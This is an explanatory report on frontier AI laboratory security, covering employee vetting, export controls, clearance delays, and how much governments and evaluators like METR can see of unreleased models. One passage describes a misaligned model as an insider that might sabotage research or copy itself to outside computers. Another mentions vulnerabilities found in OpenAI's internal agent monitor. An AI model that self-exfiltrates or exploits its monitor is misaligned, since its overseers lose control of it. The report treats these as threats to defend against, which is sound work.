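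Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs", but doubt it is strong enough. A company can check a degree certificate and phone a former employer, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files for the name of a foreign handler. The draft lists this as an open question and suggests that laboratories may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. The two-person rules partly help by reducing the harm one badly vetted employee can do.

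The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to computers outside the building. The draft does not yet contain measures designed for that threat, but many of its defences against spies, such as isolated networks, would also help.

### What Gladstone AI reported about the laboratories

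In a report for Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, Harris and Harris conclude that China's government has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including laboratory researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. A senior researcher told them that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad and that many employees were Chinese nationals.

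According to former intelligence staff quoted in the report, Chinese officials pressure researchers through relatives in China. The officials may start by restricting a relative's health care or career, and may later seize property or imprison someone. American citizens of Chinese origin can face this pressure too. Harris and Harris also describe a culture of careless hiring and gossip, and say they were hearing about unpublished training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a flaw that would have let any employee copy the company's model weights without detection. The researcher said the flaw went unrepaired for months, and didn't know whether OpenAI had since fixed it.

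Readers cannot check most of this because the interviewees are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. Harris and Harris also wanted the government to prepare for a national project to build superintelligent AI, and alarming findings support that proposal. They admit that they do not know which Chinese companies received stolen secrets, but they do cite some public evidence, including the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. Individual thefts show that the threat is real, but they don't establish that China has penetrated every laboratory. The report dates from April 2025, and Harris and Harris acknowledged that security had already improved somewhat.

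Even Harris and Harris do not propose sending foreign researchers home. They want the government to find a way to vet and clear the best of them, partly by expanding Limited Access Authorizations, which currently do not cover most code-breaking work.

### How many researchers are foreign?

About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites this figure and data from MacroPolo's talent tracker showing that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

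Neither figure measures how many laboratory employees export controls would affect. The 70 per cent includes Americans who studied abroad and people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rules do not treat as foreign. The MacroPolo figure counts conference authors, many of whom work at universities. Companies do not publish this data, so the closest available figure for the laboratories is the senior researcher's estimate in the Gladstone report, but it is also based on birthplace.

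Any broad restriction on foreigners would still affect a large part of the workforce. According to Just Security's summary, The Information reported that Trump administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether. Companies objected, and the June executive order on AI did not include the ban. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had much the same effect as a ban for a while, which revived the industry's fears.

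### What a technology control plan does

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to employ foreigners around controlled technology. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A company identifies the controlled material, works out who needs it, and keeps everyone else away until they have a licence or no longer need one. A good plan lets most foreign employees do most of their work.

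AI laboratories need to change how this system tracks access to controlled information. An aircraft manufacturer's controlled technology is mostly in drawings and files, so the company can record who opened each one. An AI model, however, can generate controlled information that was not in any file. If a foreign employee asks an unreleased model questions about missile guidance and gets a correct, detailed answer that export law controls, a file-access log would show only that the employee had used the model, which they were allowed to do.

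Just Security recommends that laboratories log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. Internal models are usually more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards, so they are more likely to produce controlled information. The logs would discourage misuse, help the company detect violations, and give it accurate records if it had to report a violation to the government. But they cannot undo a release, because the employee has already seen the answer by the time a reviewer reads the log. The logs would also contain the model's most sensitive outputs, so the company would have to guard them accordingly.

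### Three employees at one laboratory

Just Security proposes that laboratories vet people according to the harm they could do.

A French designer works on the company's public app and uses only models already available to customers. The company verifies the designer's immigration status and checks the designer's name against government lists of restricted people. Most employees would need no further vetting.

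Suppose a Brazilian researcher tests whether an unreleased model can plan cyberattacks. The company makes the same basic checks, then looks for what export officials call substantive contacts: regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, or business and financial ties there. It also logs the researcher's sessions with the model. If the tests might produce controlled technology, the company must first confirm that an exemption applies or get a licence.

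An Indian engineer who can copy the model's weights from one server to another could do far more harm than the other two, so the company would ask the engineer to complete a detailed questionnaire. It would also consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial problems, as the government does when deciding on a clearance. Vetting would continue throughout the engineer's employment. Under the SL5 Task Force's standard, the engineer would also be interviewed and could not act alone when carrying out important operations on the weights.

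The depth of these checks depends on access, not nationality. If the designer moved to the testing team, the company would have to look into the designer's foreign contacts too. Deemed-export rules do not cover Americans, so a laboratory worried about spies would have to choose to vet them too, as the SL5 draft proposes.

The two proposals differ most in how they would treat the designer. Under the SL5 draft, even employees in the least sensitive roles would fill in its long questionnaire, while under Just Security's proposal they would face only two quick checks. The lighter approach seems more practical for a company with thousands of employees, provided that its internal barriers work. Light vetting won't be enough if the designer can open a chat channel where researchers discuss an unpublished attack on encryption.

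### Chinese nationals and weapons rules

Careful vetting cannot remove every legal barrier, and the barriers are highest for Chinese nationals. The Commerce Department's rules let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers China, which trains more elite AI researchers than any other foreign country. A company must submit a separate licence application for each Chinese employee who needs controlled technology. It must include the employee's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee cannot do the controlled work while the application is pending.

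The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) set stricter rules for weapons technology, and the department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or ITAR, so it can't safely assume that a Commerce licence will be enough. Just Security concludes that laboratories may need to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but need not keep them away from models in general.

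Nationality is a poor measure of the risk that Harris and Harris describe. A Chinese citizen who left as a child and has no family there would almost certainly be refused under ITAR. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai would face no restriction, although a foreign intelligence service could more easily put pressure on them. Checks on contacts and conduct would handle both cases more sensibly, but a laboratory cannot override the State Department's policy.

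### California law and federal help

Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where state law limits secret background checks. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background. The employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation covers, get written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

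Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate working for a foreign intelligence service could ask for a copy of their background report and learn what investigators had found. But the right to a copy also protects innocent people. If an investigator confuses a researcher with someone of the same name who has worked for the Chinese military, the researcher has little hope of correcting the mistake without seeing the report.

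Federal agencies could help by keeping the sensitive information themselves and giving the laboratory only a recommendation. President Trump offered something close to this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. Section 4(c) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by 3 October). The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres.

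An agency could meet that deadline without vetting anyone, since the memorandum permits agencies to help with vetting but does not require it. The memorandum does not specify who would qualify, what agencies would check, or whether an employee could challenge the result. It is unclear whether any laboratory has received vetting help, and section 4(c) does not require agencies to publish what they provide.

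Mitch and colleagues had already described three ways such help could work. They drew on 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and on comparisons with security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Those industries have long experience of security failures, whereas AI has very little, so the comparisons can suggest ways to organise vetting but not how much vetting laboratories need.

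The government could extend full clearances to laboratory staff whose work it considers important, even without a federal contract. That would give laboratories the most thorough checks, but only for US citizens. Alternatively, investigators could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and share the results without granting a clearance. This might cover foreigners, though the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would need new legal authority to do it. In the simplest version, a laboratory would submit names, and the government would check them against its security databases and report only a pass or fail, much as it already screens transport workers.

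A pass-or-fail answer would reveal little secret information, and a laboratory could use it quickly. It could be worse for an employee than a clearance refusal, which an applicant can challenge, because a researcher who failed this check might lose a job without ever finding out why. Foreign researchers would be most at risk, because they have more foreign contacts for a database to flag and may need the job to stay in the country.

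### China's travel limits

China has reportedly discouraged its AI researchers from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them in negotiations. Anyone who went was expected to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. The Information reported soon after that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, was holding some employees' passports. These practices may have changed since then.

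RAND's levels 4 and 5 limit travel for a similar reason, since a researcher abroad is easier to approach or search. But an American laboratory would impose these limits through an employment contract, so a researcher who could not accept them could resign. Resigning would help a Chinese researcher much less if the government itself did not want that person to leave the country.

China mostly needs to keep its own experts from leaving or talking, while American laboratories depend on people who could go elsewhere. Just Security calls China the main alternative for foreign researchers and notes that its recruitment programmes have approached leading scientists with no prior ties to the country. Travel limits probably make those offers less attractive, but a Chinese researcher denied access to the best models in San Francisco might still accept one and take what they had learned with them.

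### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules against leaking can also catch employees who are trying to report a danger. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

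The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

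OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. It was not clear what information the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had previously written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security, according to Harris and Harris. A former researcher also told them that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government.

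Outsiders cannot judge the October dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have required contact with METR, and he may still have sent something company policy did not allow. An employer is entitled to punish a real leak even if the employee meant well. But if the rules on outside evaluators are vague, managers can choose which conversations to treat as leaks, and employees with bad news will be the most cautious about speaking.

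Stricter security would make such disputes more common. If a researcher discovers that an unreleased model can break a common cipher, the NSA, an outside evaluator and the public may all have reasons to want to know. Under a strict need-to-know rule, the researcher could lose their job for telling any of them without permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2 and review of employees' publications at level 4, so a laboratory that followed their scale would set up a safe way to report dangers before it began to control what its researchers could publish.

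## How long does it take a government to clear and hire people?

The US government takes an average of 243 days (about eight months) to decide whether a company employee may have a Top Secret clearance, and 197 days (about six and a half months) for a Secret one. On 2 September 2026, DCSA, which runs most background investigations, gave these figures to companies that do classified work. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published them. Laboratory staff would probably face a similar wait if the NSA made clearances compulsory for sensitive cryptography.

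Other official figures look much better, often because they leave out slow cases or whole stages. Under an approach that Congress set in 2004, agencies reported only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, began counting every case in the quarter from April to June 2026, according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The previous edition, the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, announced the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret. That figure covered only the investigation stage and left out the slowest tenth of cases.

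| Whose cases | Stages covered | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, January to March 2026 | Whole process | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| DCSA, April to June 2026 | Investigation only | Fastest 90% | 49 days | 67 days |
| DCSA, April to June 2026 | Investigation only | All | 57 days | 82 days |
| Company applicants, October to December 2025 | Whole process | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
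| Company applicants, presented in September 2026 | Whole process | All | 197 days | 243 days |

The first three rows come from the council, which groups Secret and Top Secret cases with other jobs of similar risk. The last two come from ClearanceJobs, the earlier one from *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). Even on the old measure, company applicants wait longer than the average across all agencies, which was 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025.

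Older statistics also contain errors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 42 figures on clearance times for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) and found 36 of them inaccurate. DCSA should have removed the slowest tenth of cases only once, but it also removed the slowest tenth at each stage, which made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. The official count also began only when an applicant submitted the questionnaire, so it left out as many as 15 days spent filling in and correcting the form. DCSA has since fixed its calculation, and officials have changed the definition to include those days.

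### Where the time goes

For company applicants, adjudication is now the slowest stage of the clearance process. A Top Secret case takes an average of 20 days to open, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret case takes 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages. Most of the adjudication time is presumably spent waiting in a queue, since it doesn't take an adjudicator four months to read one file.

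A year earlier, the investigation was the main cause of delay, at least across the whole government. *What DCSA Actually Does* (Jones), a recruitment firm's blog post, reports that high-risk cases closed in the summer of 2025 took 220 days, including 168 for the investigation and only 40 for adjudication. DCSA cut its backlog of investigations from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026. Many of the finished files probably reached DCSA's own adjudicators at about the same time, since the agency also makes 85 per cent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). In March 2026, industry representatives complained about rising adjudication times and asked DCSA for the causes, according to the minutes of their advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026).

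The backlog of investigations is growing again. The council's main report puts it at 121,000 for April to June 2026, but the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for the same quarter gives more than 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The council does not reconcile the two figures. The higher one includes 27,000 follow-up investigations of alerts from continuous vetting, which might account for most of the gap. The armed forces and other agencies have also submitted more applications.

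Many people start work long before the government finishes checking them. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers begin on a preliminary determination, an early decision based on the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. These decisions averaged 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones in spring 2026, though the data are patchy and only about half of agencies had responded the quarter before. Early approval depends partly on having a clean form, which is less likely for applicants with family or former employers in countries such as China or Russia.

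### What the reforms have changed

Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform programme that began in 2018, has changed how the government monitors people it has already vetted more than how it vets new applicants. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting. It has also begun introducing a simpler questionnaire to replace three forms that are more than 30 years old. People completed just over 300 of the new forms between April and June.

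Continuous vetting also creates work. The alerts officials must review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Even a harmless alert can delay a career move if nobody resolves it. LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH told the September meeting that open alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, ExecutiveGov reported. Even if a laboratory cleared its whole cryptography team, an open alert might prevent it from moving a researcher between projects.

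The reform depends on a computer system that is seven years late. In 2015 two security breaches exposed the vetting files of more than 22 million federal employees and contractors. In 2016 the Defense Department began building the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) to replace the old vetting systems, and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent about $1.1 billion on NBIS and $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. DCSA missed several more deadlines and paused the project in early 2024. It now plans to modernise the old software instead of replacing everything, which is projected to cost another $2.2 billion by 2031.

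GAO's Alissa Czyz told Congress in February 2026 that the new cost estimate was reliable but the schedule was not (*Personnel Vetting*; Czyz, 2026). She said the project's managers had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole system if they ran late. At least 46 per cent of the milestones involving NBIS had been postponed since April 2025. The government had planned to complete Trusted Workforce 2.0 by September 2026 and now aims for September 2028.

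Even so, clearances have become faster. The time for the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret cases fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, though that is still nearly twice the council's 75-day target. The improvement came while NBIS was unfinished, so DCSA can evidently save time by managing its existing work better.

### What AI speeds up

*AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported DCSA's June 2026 claim that it was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then passing them to a human. The claimed speedup covers parts of the vetting process, not the whole process from application to clearance. Software can sort records or spot a missing address in seconds, but investigators still have to wait for people such as former landlords to return their calls.

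Even if AI cut the investigation time to zero, a company applicant would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance, because opening the case takes 20 days and adjudication takes 126. If AI also halved adjudication time, the total would be 83 days. DCSA's Top Secret investigations averaged 82 days in the quarter when the official made the claim, even if some steps took only hours.

Automation might save more time at the decision stage. The eVetting service adjudicates simpler cases automatically, which the council says gets people to work weeks sooner. By June 2026, 39 of a targeted 68 agencies had adopted it. DCSA also plans to give adjudicators decision-support tools and to make virtual interviews the default by 2028. Applicants from AI laboratories may benefit less than most, because a person has to assess their foreign relatives, overseas degrees and shares in private companies.

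### British vetting times

UK Security Vetting, the British government's central vetting service, fell far short of its targets in 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It aimed to complete 85 per cent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days and 85 per cent of lower-level cases (Counter-Terrorist Checks and Security Checks) within 25 days. It met the deadline in only 7 per cent of Developed Vetting cases in April and 15 per cent of lower-level cases in September. By November, those shares had recovered to 54 and 36 per cent. The service was handling about 17,900 Developed Vetting cases and 164,700 lower-level cases a year.

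In November 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that a recovery programme at the government's vetting service had finished in April 2024 and that the service was meeting all its targets (*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, Jarvis, 2025). But when MPs asked for average processing times (*Vetting*, Jarvis, 2025) and the number of cases waiting, he gave no figures. In April 2026 he repeated that the service was meeting its targets and declined to release detailed performance data (*Defence*, Jarvis, 2026).

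If the 95-day target still applies, most British applicants get the highest clearance faster than Americans do. The comparison is rough because Britain reports the share of cases that meet a deadline, while the United States reports an average. The British government also regularly reviews its targets with the departments that use the service, so they may have changed since 2022. The system could soon change again as a result of a review that the Prime Minister commissioned in April 2026. Sir Adrian Fulford is leading the review, which covers the lessons from the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington (*Vetting Review Terms of Reference*, 2026).

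### Hiring experts in a crisis

Governments need their own cleared staff to test models and understand what laboratories tell them. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance as it tried to rebuild after staff cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Hiring is slower at intelligence agencies, where the process takes nine to twelve months on average and may include a polygraph and a psychological examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. An existing clearance may not shorten the process.

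The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concluded that the US government could not bring in outside specialists within days or weeks of an AI emergency, such as the theft of a leading model's weights. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months.

The study identified three promising routes, each with a serious drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but the employer can't be a for-profit company, which rules out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency can appoint a company's researcher as an expert or consultant, but the researcher may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost, so the researcher might have to take a large pay cut.

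Security clearances are another barrier to hiring. The institute found that a Secret clearance usually took several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence took from six months to more than a year. DCSA's later figures for company applicants fall within those ranges. Clearances also require citizenship, which excludes a large part of the American AI workforce, even in an emergency. Rules on past drug use may disqualify or deter some citizens, especially in Silicon Valley.

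Money is also an obstacle, because many laboratory employees own shares or options in their companies, which could create a conflict of interest if they advised the government. Selling their holdings makes little sense for a few weeks of public service, and restrictions on later work could last much longer than the job. The employer might also be dealing with the same crisis and refuse to release its best people.

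The institute based its assessment partly on interviews with practitioners. It admitted that nobody can be sure what an AI crisis would look like, but its point about speed does not depend on any one scenario. A government that starts hiring after an emergency begins will probably get its experts after the worst is over, so the institute favours a reserve of people cleared in advance.

### One application, eight review windows

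A Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days. At that pace, a researcher whom a laboratory put forward on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, would have received a decision on 6 December, the day Reuters reported the NSA's proposed rules.

This application's 243 days could hold eight consecutive 30-day review windows of the kind set by the June executive order. At least four major releases also fell within that period: Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Mythos 5.1. Others followed in the autumn. An applicant who waited 148 days, the average for the fastest 90 per cent across all agencies, would have been cleared on 2 September, after four full review windows. The council's 75-day target would still leave time for two.

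A clearance belongs to a person, so a researcher could use it for every later model release for as long as they needed access. The delay matters most when a company has no cleared staff, hires someone new or discovers something unexpected. Companies are not allowed to keep a reserve of cleared employees, which limits their ability to avoid the delay by clearing people early.

### Five thousand extra applicants

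A simple rule from queueing theory helps estimate how a clearance requirement would affect other applicants' waits. In a steady queue, the average wait in weeks equals the number of cases in the backlog divided by the number completed each week.

The backlog is 121,000, if the council's main report is right. DCSA does not publish a weekly completion rate that matches it, but the agency made 668,000 adjudicative decisions in 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *A background check logam is a national security problem*, or about 12,800 a week. Dividing 121,000 by 12,800 gives a wait of roughly nine and a half weeks, or 66 days. That lies between DCSA's averages of 57 days for Secret investigations and 82 for Top Secret, so the estimate is reasonable for the investigation stage. (The agency also counted 2.7 million investigations that year, but using that number would imply a wait of little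 more than two weeks, so it must include a great many quick checks.)

Adding 5,000 laboratory employees would raise the backlog to 126,000 and lengthen the average wait by less than three days. If other applications keep arriving as fast as DCSA completes them, this delay would last until the agency adds capacity.

The effect would be larger if all 5,000 needed Top Secret clearances, because only some of DCSA's staff and budget can go to such cases at any time. If those cases received a fifth of the agency's capacity, Top Secret applicants would wait about two weeks longer. Laboratory cases might also take more work than average because of the applicants' foreign ties. The NSA could avoid DCSA's queue, since Czyz lists it among the agencies that may carry out some of their own investigations, but it would then need enough investigators.

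The government might instead move laboratory applicants to the front of the queue. In this simple model, each of them would save about nine and a half weeks, and each of the 121,000 cases already waiting would take nearly three days longer. The total time saved equals the total time lost, at about 47,000 weeks. Priority processing therefore shifts delay from laboratory applicants to soldiers, contractors and new staff at other agencies, without adding capacity.

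A three-day delay is minor for most applicants without priority, but it grows each time officials give another group priority. Australia may be an example. AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, reported in November 2026 that its average time for top-level vetting had risen from 116 days to 184, while priority cases had stayed at 82 to 84. The whole increase fell on people without priority. The agency's figures do not show why the average rose, and rising demand could be the main reason.

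## How much do governments know about what the laboratories have built?

Governments know most about models that laboratories are about to release, because government staff test some of them. They know less about research in progress, where they depend on what the companies choose to report. Some officials also lack models that the public can use, because nobody has installed them on classified networks.

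A government could solve any one of these problems and still have the others. NSA staff might test every model before its release without knowing how soon a laboratory expects to build the next one. An analyst might get the newest public model on a secret network while the laboratory's own researchers use a much better one.

### How far ahead are unreleased models?

Governments may start testing a model only days before its launch. The UK AI Security Institute began testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November 2026, about a week before OpenAI launched it, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

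Anthropic never offered Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In the spring, the company calculated that the model scored about 5.8 points above the trend of earlier Anthropic models on the company's own capability index. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released publicly soon afterwards, was only about one point above the trend.

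A lead of a given number of months also represents more progress when laboratories improve their models faster. If a laboratory doubles its rate of improvement, a model it holds back for three months is as far ahead as one held back for six months would have been before.

These examples don't show what the laboratories have today, because outsiders see a model when it launches, and by then the company's researchers may have been using it for some time, perhaps to build its successor. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December came from unreleased models, so some models already have abilities that matter to national security before they launch.

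### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at a laboratory's unreleased work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free.

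*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to try the models themselves, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

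That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the same data with different assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it was.

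METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, mostly by helping people do research. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a long training run. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

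Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

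The company said the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. The company's explanation is plausible, because a rival could copy a good research idea from a sentence or two. But it is a much stronger reason to keep the details from competitors than from officials who already handle secrets.

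### Two versions of one risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on its own risks. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the factor was just below 2, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

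The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

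In an earlier, harsher review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the company had relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall level of risk.

So a careful reader of the public August report would have been more confident than Anthropic was. This is the best available measure of the gap between what a laboratory knows and what it tells outsiders, but it covers only one company and one question.

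### Evaluators with desks in the building

Anthropic has since made METR's access more permanent. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access", so that evaluators could understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them.

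Removing most of the key evidence from the November assessment does not look narrow, but that project began two months before the announcement and may have followed different terms.

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator who notices a redaction can report it but may never discover a problem outside the scope.

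People inside a company can find things that a test of the finished model would miss. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

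In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received a job offer from the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

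METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in one year, which weakens the charge that it is too close to the companies. The charge that it has too little power is harder to answer, because METR cannot compel anyone to show it anything and notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

### What reaches the government

It is unclear whether any government has received METR's unredacted findings or Anthropic's private risk report. The redaction rights that METR describes apply to what it publishes, so they do not by themselves prevent Anthropic from giving officials a full copy. METR, however, would presumably need Anthropic's permission to share confidential material. Neither company's evaluator programme depends on a government reading the results.

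Governments receive only reports of some discoveries, such as those in cryptography, and access to nearly finished models for testing before release. These help officials judge a particular discovery or model, but are much less useful for judging how fast the research is moving. To know whether the next model will arrive in three months or nine, an official would need the forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted.

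The government also has little way of knowing what laboratories don't tell it. If another laboratory had found weaknesses in encryption, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but kept quiet, officials might learn of them only through an employee, a spy or an attack.

### What Britain learned from Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute's latest cyber test shows what a government can find out when a company gives it a model. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI models can practise attacks. That range, called The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges, ending with one called Zero Energy.

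The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for the model to find. The builders of Zero Energy followed many of the usual defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find a route they did not know about.

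The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. The table adds times and costs from Constantin's account.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
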